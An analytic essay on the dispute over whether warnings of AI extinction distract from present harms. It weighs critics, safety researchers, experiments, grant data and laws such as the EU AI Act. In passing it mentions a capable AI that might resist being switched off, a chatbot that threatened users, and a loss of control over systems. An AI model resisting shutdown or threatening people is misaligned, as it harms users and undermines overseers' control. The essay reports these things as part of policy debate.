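People in AI safety had also noticed the influence of famous names, and they welcomed it. When Bengio's May post was copied to the forum LessWrong as *Yoshua Bengio: How Rogue AIs may Arise*, one commenter hoped that he and Hinton would push some of the leading researchers in their network into AI safety, or at least raise the field's standing. Both sides therefore accepted Cho's account of how prestige works, but they disagreed about whether its effects were good.

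### Gebru on Nick Bostrom

Gebru replied in a social media thread to the same May post, not to the FAQ. She objected that Bengio had prominently cited Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* did much to establish the study of existential risk from AI. She quoted an old email in which Bostrom made a racist claim about intelligence and used a slur, and she thought his later apology was even worse. She wrote that by citing him, Bengio had fully aligned himself with "TESCREAL", an acronym for a group of related movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. She told researchers to stop promoting such people before trying to save humanity.

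The word "fully" is too strong, since Bengio had distanced himself from much longtermist writing only a month before. Gebru also wrote that Bostrom's entire career had been about the supposed danger of less intelligent people having more children, but that is hard to reconcile with his book about machines. The argument that a capable system might resist being switched off is no weaker because Bostrom made it.

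But Gebru's complaint was partly about who counts as an authority. The origin of an argument matters there, because a citation from a Turing Award winner helps make someone an authority. If Black researchers see a field honour a man who wrote such an email, they have a reason not to join it, whatever they think of rogue AI. Bengio asks in Answer 16 for "all the voices" to take part, but he does not address this obstacle.

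Gebru later developed the wider argument with the philosopher Émile Torres. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a Swedish mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, called their method "grievance archaeology". He pointed out that they had quoted Hinton saying that machine takeover is a more serious threat than bias, but had cut the second half of the statement, where Hinton says that bias is happening now and that people must confront it urgently. Torres also holds that AI safety and the push to build AI as fast as possible share the same roots, so people who now ask for caution will join the race once they think alignment is solved. Häggström used to find this absurd, but he now saw some support for it because the heads of leading laboratories had signed the Statement on AI Risk and kept racing.

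### Whose interests the warnings serve

The most prominent statement of the suspicion that companies profit from talk of extinction came in June 2023, when the editors of *Nature*, responding to the wider campaign, told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, quotes their charge that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms" because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. They compared it to a magician's sleight of hand. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, reports that the editors also feared that competition over AI would raise the danger of catastrophic war. It also describes a 2024 version of the argument by the philosopher David Thorstad, who added that politicians can use existential risk to cover up their failure to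 deal with the problems AI causes now.

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, took the charge further in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They treat predictions of doom and utopia as the same hype, since both assume AI products are far more powerful than they are.

Bengio addresses this suspicion in Answer 22. He says he is not sure that superhuman AI is only a few years away and hopes it is not. But he sees a significant chance that researchers will find the missing pieces within a decade, citing the AI researchers he polled. He adds that more than 100 professors signed the Statement on AI Risk, and warns that policies must not strengthen a few companies. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who helped draft the Statement as volunteers, likewise wrote in TIME that August that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry.

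These replies show that the worry is sincere and that companies did not invent it, but a company can still benefit from an honest outsider's warning. Bengio's remark about policy is the better answer because critics can check whether a proposed law would strengthen the largest companies, whoever asked for it.

Parts of the industry also seem to see the warnings as bad for business. Aidan Gomez, head of Cohere, a company that sells AI models, raised the distraction objection in May 2023, when he told O'Brien that talk of an extinction event was harmful to "real pragmatic policy efforts". Patriquin (2025), in *They say Canada's AI industry has a doom-and-gloom problem*, found the complaint common among Canadian executives. Nicole Janssen, who runs an AI consultancy and sits with Bengio on a government advisory council, blamed him and Hinton for slow adoption of the technology. Rebecca Finlay,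 head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, said there was "only so much oxygen" the two men could take up, and wanted other people to lead on other aspects of innovation. Interests probably differ by company, since a laboratory that wants investors to believe in superintelligence may welcome warnings that a firm selling software to nervous customers would not.

### Safety researchers who made the same case

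Several people on the safety side answered much as Bengio did. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, wrote that distraction was the most common concern they had heard about the Statement. They replied that present harms and the risk of extinction share two causes. One is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. They gave the example of a healthcare algorithm that was meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most but used past spending to measure need. It discriminated against Black patients because institutions had spent less on them. The other cause is competition with too little accountability, as when Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened users.

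In his FAQ, Bengio claims that bias can be a form of misalignment but gives no real case. The health example provides one. The Dutch example fits less well. The country's tax authority relied on risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Brauner and Chan group this case with competitive pressure, but a tax office has no competitors, and a lack of accountability explains the case better.

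Their proposals go beyond Bengio's audits. They wanted governments to monitor large uses of computing power, require human oversight of critical decisions and fund far more research outside industry. Unlike Bengio in Answer 16, they conceded that work on present harms "sometimes differs" from work on extinction. The concession strengthens their case, because they needed to show only enough common ground for cooperation.

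Huw Price, a philosopher who had helped run two Cambridge centres on AI and existential risk, answered *Nature*. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), their first reply, is dated 22 July, and Price later expanded it alone. He argues that the larger a possible disaster, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He compares the editors to the NASA officials who were "appalled" in 1986 when engineers advised against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in freezing weather. The shuttle broke up, killing seven people. For a technology that threatens the species, Price suggests the risk in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit. The 5% median estimate that Bengio cites is half a million times higher, though a risk per flight is not directly comparable to the risk from an entire technology.

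Price concludes that anyone who wants to set extinction aside carries a very heavy burden of proof. He is persuasive against the editors' dismissal of existential risk as fearmongering, but less so against the distraction objection, which is about the harm done by raising the alarm. His principle weighs the harm of missing a real danger but largely leaves out who is harmed if the alarm is false or badly timed. He admits that time and money are limited, but argues that this is a reason to study near and distant risks together, so that specialists do not duplicate work or miss connections.

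Häggström made the point about resources more precise by considering safety and ethics as parts of one larger field, the study of AI's effects on society. If total attention to the field is fixed, safety can gain only at the expense of ethics. If interest in safety increases the total, ethics may also get more attention than before. Which happens is an empirical question, and early data from Erich Grunewald and others suggested that the total was growing.

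Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet. He found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, while safety researchers hardly ever objected to ethicists' work. He does not consider an innocent explanation for this asymmetry, which is that the safety side had the headlines in 2023, and people who already have public attention seldom need to ask others to be quiet.

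He still accepted longtermist arguments, but he asked researchers on his own side to use them less in public, because talk of people millions of years from now makes the danger sound remote. He preferred to say that within years AI might kill everyone now alive. This might reassure critics who distrust longtermism, but it would increase the competition for urgent attention between catastrophic risk and the harms those critics document.

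### Doubts on the safety side

Other writers who feared extinction saw more conflict between the two causes. The forum post *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* grants that the objection is correct about attention, because people can give only so much of it to AI. It lists possible replies in favor of prioritizing extinction: mass death would affect everyone, preventing it needs more preparation, a sudden jump in AI capability would leave little time, and laws against present harms already exist. The last point is only partly right, since such laws do little for people who never learn that software made a decision about them.

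Anyone who accepts these reasons should also be wary of Bengio's joint agenda. Critics cite scarcity as an argument against the Statement on AI Risk, but the same scarcity is equally a reason for safety campaigners to keep their message narrow, and the Statement was very narrow.

Some in AI safety doubted that the dispute was really about scarce attention. They argued that nobody complains about reports of incompetent police distracting from reports of corrupt police, because the same reformers usually press both. People complain of distraction when rival groups promote the two causes. On this view, accepting the extinction warnings means admitting that the people who gave them were right and their critics wrong, which raises the first group's standing on every other question about AI.

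This explains why the dispute was so heated better than a shortage of newspaper space does, and it fits the complaints of Margaret Mitchell, Petty and Gebru, which were about who deserved to be heard. But the objection is not only about rivalry. Someone who has documented wrongful arrests and thinks rogue AI is a fantasy has a good reason to keep the two issues apart, since her evidence may lose credibility by association. If standing is the problem, Bengio's argument about shared regulation does not address it, because he would also have to share his public platform with these critics.

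### What Bengio did next

Bengio's tone hardened after the FAQ, where he had called the objection "a very important point". In autumn 2023 the journalist Garrison Lovely raised it with him again in an interview, which Obsolete published early the next year as *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*. Bengio called it "not an honest argument". He said it would be stupid to choose to address either present harms or catastrophic risk completely at the expense of the other, and called the division sad. Few of his critics had proposed such a choice, and nothing he said in the interview supports his charge of dishonesty.

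His preference for the term "loss of control" over "existential risk" was a useful addition. He reasoned that people could lose control of a system that then did limited damage, much as an escaped animal may hurt a few people or many. On this view, harms range from those of a faulty chatbot to extinction, and a regulator who deals with the smaller failures gains practice for the larger ones.

In November 2023 Bengio became chair of an international scientific report on advanced AI, which the countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain had requested. Critics could use the report to judge how he balanced present harms against catastrophic risks. In July 2024 he described the interim version as covering current human rights issues, privacy, democracy, copyright and concentrated power, as well as dangerous misuse. The first full edition, in January 2025, also had sections on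 bias and environmental damage.

The second edition, of February 2026, is narrower. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins describes its subject as "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems. These include some present harms. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* lists deepfakes among the report's main concerns, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks. But the series covers general-purpose AI, so it leaves out much of what Petty described. A face-recognition system that leads police to the wrong man, for example, is built for a single task. Bengio did not choose this scope alone. Governments commissioned the series, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that more than 100 experts contributed and together had full discretion over the content.

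He had more freedom with LawZero, the non-profit he launched in June 2025, three months after he stepped down as Mila's scientific director. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reports that it began with $30 million to build a safe "non-agentic" AI, one without goals of its own, which could help check large companies' systems. The idea goes back to Answer 8 of the FAQ, where Bengio was confident that researchers could build a superhuman "oracle" that answers questions and has no goals. He also saw that anyone could write a simple program around the oracle that uses its answers to pursue a goal. The design is therefore safe only if laws and institutions stop people from misusing it.

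An AI that honestly reports how sure it is could help with some present harms, such as false medical advice from a chatbot, but it would not help a tenant whose landlord demands a face scan. Bengio's reasons for the project also mostly concern the future. That October he said that even a 1% chance of extinction, or of destroying democracy, was unacceptable, and he spoke to the United Nations Security Council about the "unprecedented threat" from uncontrolled frontier AI.

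Since 2023, Bengio has put most of his visible effort into advanced systems and the catastrophes they might cause. This does not contradict Answer 16, because a society can address both present harms and catastrophic risks while each person specialises in one, and few people are better placed than he is to work on the design of safe AI. But he offered his early work on the Montréal Declaration as evidence that he cared about both, and he has started nothing comparable for present harms since. In July 2024 he wrote that severe threats to democracy and human rights deserved "much more attention than they are currently getting", but he has mostly left it to others to give them that attention.

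## Whether attention to catastrophe has taken from present harms

In Answer 16, Bengio says that media attention to existential risk was speeding up the political discussion of AI regulation, and that this was helping efforts to address present harms "more than any other previous attempt". As evidence, he cites recent declarations on the subject by US President Joe Biden and British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak.

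The timing is consistent with Bengio's claim. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* reports that by the end of May 2023, 10 Downing Street had invoked extinction risk and a White House strategy document had mentioned it. But neither statement was a law, and ChatGPT had by then made politicians more interested in AI of every kind. To confirm the claim, one would have to show that rules on discrimination, surveillance or fraud came sooner or were stronger because politicians had heard about extinction risk. The claim would be weaker if such rules stalled while rules on catastrophic risk went ahead. The phrase "any other previous attempt" also makes his claim harder to establish, because the European Commission had proposed its AI Act, with duties for hiring and credit software, in April 2021, long before most politicians had heard that AI might cause extinction.

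The distraction objection also needs checking in several places, because extinction warnings might affect what newspapers cover, what foundations fund and what legislatures pass even if they leave ordinary people's worries unchanged.

### What people worry about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans, then 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, then 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real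 headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Not every study asked for all three ratings. The catastrophe headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The same rating for present harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third study was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses (they had registered 69 in advance).

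In the second study, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this difference just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (P = 0.051). The third study measured impact again with more people and found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. The drop in the second study was therefore probably noise, but it is a reason not to say that the experiments rule out distraction.

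The forum post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* overstates the findings when it calls them "rather definitive" and takes them to show that warnings of extinction clearly increase concern about present harms. Only the increase in the first study survived correction, and Hoes and Gilardi later realised that their capability question may have mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be.

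The experiments also provide little evidence about legislatures and funders. A participant who gives catastrophe a higher rating can still give bias a ten, but a committee with one free afternoon has to pick a subject. Participants read five headlines once, while an official may hear the same warning for months from people she trusts. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of real extinction headlines, so the experiments measured the effect of reading a few more.

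Other survey evidence also suggests that extinction has not become the public's main worry. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. This is awkward for Bengio's critics, but also for Bengio, because extinction warnings seem to be a poor way of getting voters to demand anything. If the warnings did speed up regulation, they probably did so by alarming ministers and officials directly.

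At least one prominent critic has changed his mind. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, co-wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* with two others. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, he wrote, as quoted in the same forum post, that he had been wrong about distraction and had thought so for over a year. He applied this to policy as well as to individual opinion. In his view, the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other since Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, though they were generally unwilling to work together. He named only the order as an example, but he had little to gain from admitting he was wrong.

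### Coverage, research and grants

In December 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety side, looked beyond surveys for evidence that attention to catastrophic risk distracts from present harms. He had noticed that people kept asserting or denying this without checking it. He considered policies, Google searches, ethics advocates' social media followers, grants, and the parallel with environmentalism.

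For the searches, Grunewald estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, after allowing for interest in AI generally. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a topic's searches normally vary, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in Emily Bender by 0.4, while interest in copyright fell by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to tell from zero. Grunewald treated copyright as the only present harm that might have lost attention, but his figures also show a fall of 0.1 for "AI ethics", with a margin of error that excludes zero. His method relies on the assumption that no other hidden factor drives both kinds of search, which he did not believe himself.

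Ethics advocates gained Twitter followers faster during and after the extinction coverage of spring 2023 than before it. Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, gained followers in sudden jumps. This is some evidence against the claim that the warnings silenced ethics advocates. But all three were publicly disputing the warnings, and their new followers may have come for that dispute rather than to hear about present harms such as wrongful arrests.

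The figures on grants are easier to interpret. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two years. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures show that funding did not disappear at once. They cannot show how much there would have been without the warnings. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so any slower effect would have come after the period Grunewald examined.

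Grunewald's last comparison, with air pollution, bears on Bengio's analogy with climate change. Air pollution contributes to about one death in ten worldwide, yet campaigners against it rarely complain that climate change is a distraction. An air pollution expert whom Grunewald cites thought climate change had not distracted from the problem, because rich countries turned to the climate after getting their air under control and poor countries never forgot about theirs. Grunewald was less sure, because deaths from air pollution could have fallen even if climate change had taken attention from it. He also thought that hardly anyone complains because very few environmentalists care only about current damage, whereas many people in AI care only about present harms.

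Later studies of news and research have mixed results. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news coverage of AI risks with the research literature and found that journalists emphasized tangible harms to society more than researchers did. Misinformation, which 46% of the academic papers mentioned, was more prominent in the news. The press therefore does not seem to have focused mainly on extinction, but comparing journalists with researchers cannot show whether present harms would otherwise have received more coverage.

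Research inside companies has moved in the direction the critics feared. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers published by five leading AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies focused increasingly on alignment and on testing models before release, and less on bias. By the end of that period, only the academics still worked on ethics and bias. Just 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses.

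Someone who believes the distraction objection could cite this as proof, since attention to alignment rose and attention to bias fell. Strauss and colleagues blame business incentives instead. A company has little reason to publish research showing that its product harms customers, especially with lawsuits pending, whereas alignment research also makes a chatbot do what customers ask and so helps to sell it. Their explanation would seem better to me than distraction, except that universities, which have no products to protect, devoted only 6% of their papers to the same high-stakes matters. Strauss and colleagues point out that outside researchers cannot get data on how people use these systems, which would explain the low figure even if worry about extinction played no part.

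Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of safety and ethics papers at academic conferences. They describe the distraction objection as one source of the split between the fields, and use the phrase "deferred justice" for the fear that equity will have to wait until somebody has dealt with speculative risks. They decline to judge whether the objection is correct. Two of the three specialised conferences in their sample are mainly about ethics and society, which helped to produce the near-equal totals, so the totals do not settle the question either.

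### The argument step by step

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six co-authors, sets out the objection as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate while asking to regulate themselves.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
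- Political leaders write their proposals for future AI rather than for the AI people use now.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Swoboda and his co-authors doubt both. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives are prominent in policy debates because they were already powerful, and executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played down risks. On politicians, they cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes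 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. He argued that the vetoed bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive, which is close to what people in AI ethics say.

They are less convincing about companies. They cite two cases as evidence that companies do not steer discussion towards the future. Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. Neither case shows what the companies' lobbyists say to legislators.

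They answer the second premise much as Häggström did, by arguing that attention to one cause need not take attention from the other. They concede that there may still be some distraction, and that the two causes sometimes call for different work. For example, removing bias and abuse from training data might be a priority for someone concerned with present harms but useless to someone who fears a rogue AI.

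They conclude that the objection is "largely unsupported", which seems right on the evidence they consider. However, their main data on public interest and funding are Grunewald's, so the paper does not independently confirm his findings. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, also has a professional interest in the result, because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

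In *AI and the falling sky* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2024), Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue that the diversion is real. They think that stories of annihilation spread easily and get more weight than the odds justify, and that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead debates on ethics. They also object to longtermism, and say that the philosopher William MacAskill, one of its best-known defenders, concedes that it favours moving resources away from present concerns such as global poverty. A funder who accepted that reasoning would deliberately move money away from present harms, and no survey of newspaper readers would detect the shift.

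Jecker and colleagues do not measure whether attention was diverted, and some of their figures are evidence against it. They cite a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists about AI in research, taken months after the extinction warnings had filled the news. Most of the scientists worried about immediate problems, and 58% thought AI tools could entrench bias. The paper also reports that industry has come to publish far more on AI ethics than universities do, but those figures stop in 2022, before the warnings began. It recommends taking extinction by AI seriously alongside present harms, AI's benefits, and other threats such as nuclear war and drug-resistant infections, a position Bengio could accept almost entirely.

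*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further, calling the existential-risk narrative an ideological distraction from surveillance capitalism and a bubble in AI investment. It argues that governments should deal first with the risks that are documented. But one risk it counts as documented, that more than 300 million jobs are "at risk", is a forecast, so critics also want governments to act on some harms that have not happened yet. Separating observed harms from speculative ones is harder than they tend to assume.

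### Laws and institutions since 2023

Biden's executive order is the best evidence for Bengio's claim. It dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and also required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called the order "quite comprehensive". She had warned that same month that talk of hypothetical harms could shift resources away from real ones. Four months after the FAQ, extinction warnings had not pushed present harms off the American agenda. It is less clear whether the warnings had helped to put those harms on the agenda, since the White House had already published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights in 2022.

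Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The change of government ended both the reporting duties for large models and the measures on discrimination, so neither concern displaced the other.

The critics have a better case in Britain. Sunak's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 held four roundtables on risks. Three were about subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, complained that the summit and a parallel G7 process had favoured speculative dangers over documented ones. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories, from discrimination to the extraction of labour and natural resources. Their literature search ended in October 2023,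 so the review shows how much evidence was available to the summit's organisers, but not how the summit affected policy.

The organisers said that they did not mean to play down bias or misinformation, and that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with them. Grunewald found this reasonable, because a summit suits dangers that cross borders, but he still counted the agenda as some evidence that catastrophic risk was crowding out present harms. The organisers' defence also depends on those other bodies dealing with the harms left off the agenda. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute, which it had set up at the time of the summit, the AI Security Institute, and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks and added a team on criminal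 misuse, including child abuse images and fraud.

When the institute, which grew out of concern about catastrophe, narrowed its remit, it dropped bias and kept the gravest dangers. Nothing else in the record comes as close to what the critics predicted. But by then Sunak had lost office, the new government wanted AI to bring economic growth, and the US government had turned against rules on bias. Extinction warnings may have shaped the institute's original purpose, but they do not explain the timing of the change. The change also brought more attention to some present harms, since fraud and fabricated abuse images already have victims.

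The European Union's AI Act is the one major law that covers both hiring tools and frontier models, the kind of shared regulation Bengio's argument requires. It came into force in August 2024. Duties for general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most powerful, began to apply a year later. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The rules on advanced models went ahead while the rules on discrimination waited, which on paper counts against Bengio. But the Commission said the technical standards were late, and companies had lobbied hard for a delay, neither of which has much to do with extinction. The delay still shows that a law covering both kinds of harm can evidently protect people from one sooner than from the other.

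California did more about both catastrophic risk and present harms in 2025. Newsom signed a milder law on catastrophic risk, which requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Two weeks later he signed another that requires companion chatbots to have safeguards for users who talk of suicide. The two laws make the simplest form of the objection hard to maintain, though they do not prove that attention is unlimited.

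The forum post that quotes Narayanan suggests that, if anything, attention to present harms has hurt work on catastrophic risk. According to the post, concerns from AI ethics had made the word "safety" so unpopular with the Trump administration that people worried about extinction struggled to get a hearing. If so, political hostility to one cause can hurt the other whether or not their supporters cooperate, and an alliance has a drawback that Bengio does not mention.

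### How likely each harm is

Grunewald came to think the argument about distraction was itself a distraction from the disagreement over how large the risk is. People who call talk of extinction a diversion mostly believe the risk is tiny or unknowable, while people who defend such talk mostly believe the risk is substantial. If the two sides agreed on the size of the risk, he argued, they would soon agree on how much attention it deserves.

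*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated a range of AI risks, including both kinds of harm. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views. Dangerous capabilities, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or failure, received an average severity rating of 3.49 out of 5 and a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm. False information that leads people into harmful decisions received 3.44 and 12.8%. The margins of error on the two percentages overlap slightly.

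Misinformation is on nearly every critic's list of present harms, yet these experts gave it about a one-in-eight chance of becoming a catastrophe. That supports Bengio's habit of treating damage to democracy as part of catastrophic risk, and it makes the choice between the two causes less stark than either side's slogans suggest. But people who agreed on every probability in the study could still disagree about how much a government should spend to prevent present harms such as wrongful arrests.
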